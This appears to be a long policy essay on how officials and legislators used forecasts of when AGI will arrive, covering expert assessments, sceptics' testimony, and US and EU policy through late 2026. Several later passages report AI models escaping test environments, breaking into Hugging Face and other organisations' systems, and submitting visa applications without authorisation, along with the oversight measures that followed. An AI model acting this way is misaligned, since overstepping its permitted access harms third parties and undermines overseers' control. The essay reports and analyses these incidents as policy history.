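The IPCC is more explicit about probabilities. It uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. In 2021 it said that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, based on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Bengio and colleagues used similar language in their October 2025 update when they reported a British government forecast that AI would "almost certainly" (95–100% probability)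 make cyberattacks more effective by 2027.

AI forecasters have nothing like the physics behind a climate model, and Bengio and colleagues said in the interim report that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress. Even the IPCC has generally avoided saying how likely its emissions scenarios are, because they depend on what governments and companies choose to do. It instead estimates the warming that would follow from each one. The OECD's four AI scenarios are closer to this practice than they first appear.

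The reports do not give probabilities for particular abilities within each scenario. The 2026 edition came closest when it projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the current trend continued. It assumed that task length would double every seven months, about half the pace that METR reported that November. The 2026 edition also warned that progress could accelerate, but an official who wanted a number would have used the projection based on the slower pace.

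Expert surveys give dates and probabilities. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. A planner can use that figure without caring much about the median date, but shouldn't take it too literally, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

Averages also don't show how much experts disagree. Ten experts who all say 2050 have the same average as ten who are evenly split between 2030 and 2070, but the second group gives a government much more reason to prepare now. The most useful assessment would probably report each group's median and spread, explain why the groups differ and describe how weak the evidence is, without requiring agreement on a single date.

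Some people would still quote the number and leave out the rest. Senator Blumenthal did roughly this with Amodei's estimate for biological weapons, and a probability attributed to Bengio would be quoted more widely. I think the risk is worth taking, because officials who get no number from scientists can easily get one from a company.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so the pace of progress is only part of its subject.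 The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The January 2025 Safety Report had called this problem the "evidence dilemma".

The UN panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

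The range matches METR's two estimates for task length, so it probably comes from the same data. Officials who read both assessments should be careful not to count them as independent findings, especially as Bengio helped lead both.

The panel has also responded to events faster than a yearly report would allow. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the incident, along with a press release titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. This position is more useful than saying that experts disagree, because officials often take a lack of proof as reassurance.

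Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio was concerned with accountability, but the objection also applies to timelines. Forecasting when AGI will arrive partly means forecasting how much companies will spend and what governments will let them do. An official who treats the date as fixed may forget that governments can change it.

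### How officials have used the assessments

Ministers have endorsed the Safety Report more visibly than they have used it. In a joint foreword to the January 2025 edition, the British and French technology ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, wrote of frontier AI that experts were "continuing to disagree on its trajectory". This is a fair summary of the findings, but a foreword commits a minister to very little. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the latest edition on its page *International AI safety report 2026* and names the country's representative on the panel. The page shows that the department knew of the report, but not that anyone there changed their view of when AGI will arrive.

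The International AI Safety Report seems to have had less influence on the European Commission. Juha Heikkilä, an official in the Commission's AI Office, was the EU's nominee on the panel for the January 2025 edition and reviewed the text, which gave slow progress as much support as rapid progress. Four months after that edition came out, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. Her speechwriter may not have consulted the report, or may have preferred a bolder claim.

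The report's influence is also hard to trace because it makes no policy recommendations that a law could carry out. Before India's AI summit in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer, for its article *Yoshua Bengio*, that he hoped the new edition would start serious conversations there but didn't expect treaties.

### A meeting at the US Capitol

Some American lawmakers and experts have tried to plan for AGI without settling when it will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, published in January 2026, describes a meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people attended, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, officials, and experts from industry and research institutes such as RAND.

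Estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Some participants didn't want to base policy on any single forecast, because so many had been wrong, while several pointed out that experts kept moving their predicted dates earlier. But they broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten the economy and national security, and that the uncertainty made early planning more important. They preferred to define AGI by what it could do, such as automating much of research and development, rather than by test scores.

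The participants favoured "no-regrets" measures, steps worth taking no matter when AGI arrived. The Federation of American Scientists listed options from the discussion, including government testing of models, war games, a system for developers to report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a good reason to fund testing and war games, which are cheap and would help with existing AI too. It is a weaker reason to fund a new centre, which would need staff and money for years. If AGI turned out to be decades away, much of the centre's planning would be out of date before anyone used it. Officials therefore still need some idea of the odds that AGI will arrive soon before they commit to expensive preparations.

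The agreement also may not reflect what Congress thinks. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, co-hosted and funded the meeting. People who consider AGI a fantasy are less likely to attend such an event. Both named lawmakers are Democrats, and the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether either shared the general view.

One option was a set of signposts that would show when AI was becoming more general and autonomous. In 2016, the White House's science council had recommended tracking similar milestones.

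## Sceptics who argued to officials against near-term AGI

People who thought AGI was far off made their case to officials at Senate hearings and forums, during fights over European and Californian laws and, by 2025, from inside the White House. Some were researchers who doubted that current methods could produce AGI. Others expected society to adopt it slowly, or thought AI companies predicted near-term AGI because doing so benefited them. The best connected were investors and companies that stood to lose money if governments regulated AI as though AGI were near.

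### What language models lack

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the technical case against near-term AGI to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he admitted that language models had surprised him, but wrote that they had "limited abilities to reason" and were far from human intelligence. He pointed out that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while AI had yet to produce a useful household robot.

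LeCun has argued this more fully in public talks. A language model learns by predicting text, and text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text. A model that has only read about falling plates may write well about them but still be bad at planning how to carry one. LeCun therefore thought AGI would need a different kind of system, one that learns how the world behaves and plans by predicting the results of its actions.

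The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript of LeCun's testimony, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists fourteen senators as present, one more than had come to hear Altman in May. One of them, Mike Rounds, introduced the bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI two years later, so he still thought AGI worth planning for even if LeCun had convinced him it was far off.

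Meta had an interest in the argument because it published its models for anyone to download, which is easier to defend if the models are nowhere near AGI. LeCun spent much of his testimony defending that practice. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of system he favours, so he now stands to gain if language models are a dead end.

Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman, stressed that AI models are unreliable. Small error rates add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. This is a serious objection to AI that works alone, though it assumes that the model can't notice and fix its own mistakes.

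O'Shaughnessy told policymakers in 2023 that developers might run out of good training text and money, and that AGI would probably require new technical breakthroughs. He also worried that if governments believed in short timelines, they might require licences for training models, which could shut out small companies. Fear of superintelligence could also push Washington towards harsher restrictions on China than the benefits justified. A Lawfare rebuttal of Aschenbrenner similarly warned national security readers that a government that expects superintelligence within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs.

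### Slow adoption and uncertain odds

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and courts may take even longer to benefit from AI, because their mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, officials should ask when AGI will affect society rather than when it will arrive, because the effects could come decades later.

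The argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research the day they finish training it, and for criminals, who also don't have to go through procurement.

The pair have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policymakers to use. An insurer can estimate risk from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. There are no past AGIs to count and no theory for calculating what one would do, so a stated probability is mostly somebody's judgement.

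Some sceptics also estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who cited Narayanan and Kapoor, gave senators an estimate in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023). He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at under 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it would gain the means at under 1%. He multiplied these to get one in 10 million over a century.

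Ng called the numbers hypothetical, and the answer is sensitive to them. If each is ten times too low, the answer becomes one in 10,000. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to obtain nuclear weapons would probably be good at evading other AI systems. Ng supported his first figure by saying that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face show that a model can know the rules and still break them, though they were a long way from causing extinction.

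Ng's estimate was also about danger, not about when AGI would arrive.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, asks who benefits when officials believe AGI is close. It argues that the promise of AGI is now used to shut down other arguments, to justify more investment, more data centres and less regulation, and to make current systems' failures look temporary. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway. The institute also recalls the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion in the 1980s on a promise of general advances in AI and failed by its own standards.

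Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that lawmakers were in a "hype moment" and already had rules they could apply, The Hill reported.

Like the scientists' letter to von der Leyen, this is a reason to check companies' claims, but it doesn't prove that AGI is far away. The AI Now Institute cites evidence on that point, including the survey Salvaggio described, in which 84% of the AI researchers also said that the neural networks behind large models are insufficient for AGI. But it exaggerates when it says that companies constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away".

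The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, listened to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI start-ups, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). In October 2023, a week before he was due at one of Schumer's forums, Andreessen wrote that a pause in AI development that allowed preventable deaths would be "a form of murder". He was assuming that AI would soon be powerful enough to save many lives, so he was sceptical mainly of its danger and of regulation, rather than of its abilities.

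### Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Schumer and three colleagues, including Rounds, held nine closed forums in autumn 2023 with more than 150 experts. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with long-term risks. In his opening remarks, Schumer asked the experts how many more breakthroughs on the scale of ChatGPT it would take to reach superintelligence (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023).

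The sceptics' written statements mostly didn't address whether AGI was near. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained that people predicting the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data", and warned that big companies would use licensing to keep out start-ups. The pause letter and the extinction statement did contain little data. But in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he also claimed, without giving any data, that the industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining AI models' reasoning. The industry had not solved it, and five months later the senators' own report still described some AI systems as opaque.

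Two think tank witnesses had less obvious stakes. Omaar (2023) said in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that it was misleading to claim developers were building a god-like AI, though Omaar's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes money from technology companies. Haven (2023) asked senators in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* to deal with present problems rather than "unverifiable risks". Bengio and the head of MIRI were also there to argue the other side, according to the list in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* from Schumer's office.

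Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many of the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Weber (2023) reported in *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios* that he also said competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, an argument Casado and Ng had both made. But Schumer said open source had come up in every forum, so they can't be solely responsible for his view.

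The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in May 2024. They recognised a "significant level of uncertainty" about AGI and asked Senate committees to define it and work out how likely it was. They also wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and innovation. Neither side had won the argument about timing, but supporters of rapid development got most of what they wanted.

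### Brussels and Sacramento

The same arguments nearly led the EU to drop binding rules on general-purpose models from its AI Act. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the rules with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French start-up that publishes some of its models openly, had lobbied for regulating products built with AI rather than the models themselves. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told *The New York Times* that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI.

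Mistral would have had to comply with the rules, so its view was as self-interested as OpenAI's. The negotiators kept the rules but exempted open models from some of them unless the models posed systemic risk. Days after they finished, Mistral announced a €385 million investment round led by Andreessen Horowitz. The French and German governments probably cared more about having European AI champions than about AGI timelines.

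SB 1047, a California bill debated in 2024, would have made developers test models costing more than $100 million for the ability to cause mass casualties or similar disasters. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Li, a Stanford scientist, had met Biden the year before, and Andreessen Horowitz had backed her start-up. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones.

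Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the biggest ones, and that the bill ignored whether people were using AI in risky settings. Andrew Ng had made a similar argument to senators in 2023, comparing the regulation of large models to regulating powerful electric motors instead of the machines that contain them. Newsom didn't say that AGI was far away, and he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a narrower law on transparency. The sceptics had influenced which rules he would accept, but there is no evidence that they changed when he expected AGI to arrive.

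### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). Leaders had met at Bletchley Park 15 months earlier mainly to discuss safety.

According to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance argued that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies. The second point closely resembles Casado's. Vance also said that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings".

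That last remark was the closest Vance came to stating a view about AGI, and he offered no evidence for it. Taken literally, it rules out the AI that OpenAI and Anthropic say they are trying to build. But it was part of a promise to workers, and a politician can promise that machines won't replace people without having any view of what machines will be able to do. Vance also called AI one of the most promising technologies in generations. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted Vance's caveat that not all safety concerns should "go out the window".

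The speech is good evidence of the administration's priorities and poor evidence of its timeline. Vance gave no date for AGI, early or late.

### GPT-5 and the verdict on "imminent AGI"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on Twitter that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted that he was also a technology investor and podcast host.

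Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced Sacks's post in full. The post did not name GPT-5. Sacks wrote that the pessimists had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had clustered around similar scores, kept overtaking one another and begun to specialise. He also called AGI overhyped, noting that people still had to set models' goals and check their work, but conceded that the situation "could change".

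His observations were mostly accurate, but they didn't contradict the forecasts he was attacking. Close competition in 2025 showed that no take-off had happened yet, and hardly anyone claimed it had. Forecasters who expected a take-off thought it would start once AI could do most AI research, and few thought that would happen by August 2025. In "AI 2027", several rivals' models still match one of the leading company's systems in early 2026, and the superhuman coder arrives a year later.

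Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing on Twitter that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, and was a main author of the administration's AI plan. He gave no evidence in the post and didn't say what he meant by "imminent". He was right if he meant within a year, but no product launch in 2025 could have proved that AGI wouldn't arrive within five.

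GPT-5 seemed to matter so much largely because of its name. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been much bigger than the model before, so people expected another leap. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* explained that GPT-5 wasn't significantly bigger, and that OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by giving the name to o3, the reasoning model it had released in April. The launch also went badly for reasons that had little to do with the model's intelligence, including a faulty system for choosing which version answered a question. OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, so users compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the week before.

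Officials could learn more from METR's measurements. The best model of February 2025 had a time horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 1 hour 40 minutes by early August, and doubling every four months to about 2 hours 35 minutes. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

A disappointing release should still have changed some minds a little. An official who had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20%, and thought a disappointing GPT-5 was twice as likely if AGI wasn't coming by then, should have lowered the estimate to about 11%. That's a meaningful change but far from a disproof, and anyone who had also read METR's result should have lowered their estimate less.

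The sceptical reading was convenient for the administration. That same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which is much easier to defend if AGI is far off. Ben Buchanan had the opposite incentive when he defended the export controls. Transformer worried that people like Sacks would now have a false sense of security. Congress evidently still considered the question open, because in December it ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

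Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by May 2026 the administration was considering government review of new models after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed it. Krishnan and Sacks still opposed licensing. When Krishnan left office in July, he said "there will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*). In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Their opposition to regulation probably never depended much on when they expected AGI.

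### How the arguments fared in 2026

LeCun's claim that language models had limited abilities to reason was fair in 2023, but OpenAI's results of July 2026 show that it is now wrong about mathematics. Those results also count against a claim the AI Now Institute endorsed, that AI can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. If a new proof counts as a remix of known steps, so do most human proofs. The results don't bear on LeCun's dishwasher example, because proving a theorem doesn't show whether a robot can handle plates.

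He could reply that the 2026 models are no longer the plain text predictors he criticised. Developers now train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length and use tools. These changes support the view that AGI needed new ideas. But O'Shaughnessy wrote about the need for breakthroughs in September 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model a year later, so that need turned out to be a poor reason to expect a long wait.

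Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which was badly wrong as a forecast of the pace of progress. The clearest evidence is in software, where models now finish week-long tasks about half the time, which they could hardly do if they couldn't catch their own errors. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because that success rate is too low for most employers.

The evidence from AI research is mixed. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the internal tasks that would take a person a few hours. But if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is roughly right, AI is already having a large effect in the industry where slow adoption matters least. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about other industries remains open, because they expected change over decades and a year or two of results can't refute that.

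Sacks was right that competition would stay close, at least among released models. Krishnan's verdict looks much less accurate, because forecasters who in 2025 had shifted to later dates for AGI shifted back toward earlier ones in 2026.

Informed sceptics now give dates that would have sounded radical ten years ago. In 2023 Marcus suggested to the Senate that AGI might be 50 years away, though only as a supposition. After GPT-5 was released, he wrote in *The New York Times* that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, but he clarified elsewhere that he expected AGI in about 8 to 15 years (between 2033 and 2040). An official who read only the article would probably have guessed a much later date.

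Ege Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely. In a debate in November 2026, he gave even odds that machines will be able to do all human work by 2040.

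## DeepSeek, Mythos and other capability shocks, 2025 to 2026

A capability shock is a release or result that shows officials an AI ability they had not expected so soon. ChatGPT was one, and several more followed from January 2025. Over that period the US government went from mocking worries about AI safety to asking companies to let it see their models before release. The change was large, but it mostly concerned what AI could already do, especially to computer networks, rather than when AGI would arrive.

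### DeepSeek and the distance to China

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On several maths and coding tests it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, far less than people thought American companies were spending. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

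That day Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he thought a cheaper method could also be good for the country. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote on Twitter that the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, who had heard Amodei and Bengio testify about timing in 2023, introduced a bill to cut off trade in AI with China. In April, a House committee on competition with China published a report on DeepSeek covering spying, censorship, smuggled chips and the copying of American models.

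None of them said anything about when AGI would arrive, although R1 offered some evidence on the question. DeepSeek's researchers reported training the model largely by rewarding correct answers to problems a computer could check, and found that it learned to reason at greater length as training went on. If such a simple method worked for a company with limited access to the best chips, other companies could copy it, and reasoning models would probably improve fast. A forecaster could reasonably have moved their AGI date slightly earlier. But OpenAI had already shown with o1 and o3 that reasoning models worked, so most of the evidence about the pace of progress was public by December 2024.

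DeepSeek's model was surprising because a Chinese company had built it. Officials in Washington had spent years thinking about America's lead over China, so they could readily use news about China's position. But learning that China was four months behind, rather than a year, would give them little information about when AGI will arrive.

The $5.6 million figure was also misleading because it left out earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Amodei argued in an essay later that month that DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the existing trend in efficiency. He also wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and used this to argue for strict controls on chip exports. Officials who followed the DeepSeek story could have come across this short timeline, but it was a developer's forecast, and R1's release was not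 a test of it.

R1 probably made administration officials less patient with safety concerns, if it changed their attitude at all. Three weeks after the release, Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's Claude Mythos had the opposite effect in spring 2026. Anthropic and its partners said the model could scan vast amounts of code by itself, find previously unknown security flaws and chain them together, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). Chaining matters because one flaw may only let an intruder read a file, while three or four used in the right order can give the intruder control of the whole machine. The model worked on all kinds of software, including operating systems and web browsers.

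Software companies can use a tool like this to find and fix their own flaws, but criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Whoever uses it first has the advantage, so Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave a preview to about 50 companies.

Anthropic's claims about Mythos were easier to check than most of what officials had heard from AI companies, because the firm that wrote a piece of software can confirm whether a reported security flaw exists. Platformer reported that by early May the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, so at least one part of the government didn't have to rely on a briefing. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 now matched Mythos's abilities, which made Anthropic's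 claims harder to dismiss as exaggeration.

### The White House plans a review

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. Executives had done most of the explaining in 2023, but officials now had their own plan, which the companies helped to shape.

*The New York Times* reported in early May that the administration was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives. One option was a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had dropped the word "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025, saying that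 innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump reportedly changed his mind after Sacks raised concerns. Sacks had recently left his White House job for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. The marketing news site PPC Land quotes a consultant who attributed the delay to wider industry pushback. Trump himself said the policy could dull America's technological edge, Newsday reported.

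Trump signed a milder version of the order on 2 June. It asks companies for only a month of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a promise not to stifle the industry with burdensome rules, but then says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". A memorandum on national security followed on 6 June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the two documents together as a more cautious stance, though he notes that both are also presented as speeding up the adoption of AI.

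The dispute over whether a review should last 90 days or 30 was partly about the pace of progress, whether or not anyone described it that way. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated that November, it grows by about 20% in 30 days and by nearly 80% in 90. A long review therefore sets a company back much more when progress is fast, which is also when the government has the most reason to want one.

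The June order is good evidence of changed belief even though it is voluntary. It revived a weaker form of the Biden order that Trump had revoked, which invited ridicule and annoyed allies such as Sacks, and the administration would not have done that without a reason.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't easily tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

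The published reasons differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* mentions a concern that a group linked to China had got access to Mythos. Both reasons could be true, and neither is about AGI.

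Late in June, Lutnick let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing significant progress in talks with Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became generally available again, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported. Lutnick kept the right to change the terms.

Europeans learned that the US government could switch off a model they hoped to use. Before the ban, the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, Ursula von der Leyen told leaders, with Amodei in the room, that both sides would benefit if people and companies could use the best models safely. A year earlier she had said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and now she was bargaining over a product that already existed.

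### The incidents of summer 2026

Until July, officials had mostly worried about what people might do with AI. That month OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases and Meta had disclosed one. In Anthropic's cases, models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission.

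These were developers' disclosures, but a company gains little by admitting that it lost control of a product.

On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the European Commission announced that it was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies, but the incidents can't have been the reason for the expansion. Two years earlier, the EU's AI Act had set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and recruiting 38 civil servants takes longer than a week. The incidents did make the new team look timely, and McNeil (2026) connects the disclosure and the expansion in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, more firmly in the headline than in the text.

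The incidents had a clearer effect in Washington. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September calls for the companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The June restrictions had dealt with hostile people getting round a model's safeguards, but this wording covers models that do something nobody asked for, which is almost exactly what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer.

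In an October case, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The case prompted the first action of a new White House task force on AI. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

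In the spring, officials feared that people would misuse capable AI systems. By the autumn, they also feared that the systems might act on their own. AI safety researchers had warned about loss of control for years, but the 2026 incidents, which were a mild version of it, seem to have done more than those warnings to bring the concern into US policy.

### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official term

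On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that he was inaugurating an era. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that agencies are to use the term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law.

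The order applies the word "superintelligence" to everything agencies used to call AI, presumably including mail-sorting software, so the name doesn't show that the US government believes superintelligence has arrived. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will jump sharply in the autumn of 2026 for the same reason, and that jump won't be evidence of a change in the government's beliefs.

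The accord signed the same day has more substance. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
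- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei said the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and seemed to consider the matter largely settled.

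Trump announced the task force, named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Choosing an intelligence chief fits a government that saw AI mainly as a security problem. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

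At that meeting the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's topics as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The force did not ask when superintelligence would arrive. Sacks may help write the report if these advisers are the council he joined in the spring. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early.

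The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the task force and set some. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could therefore meet all its commitments on time without having a completed audit by summer 2027.

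### The mathematics results of the autumn

In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. The proof is arguably better evidence about AGI timelines than Mythos, because generations of the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to find one.

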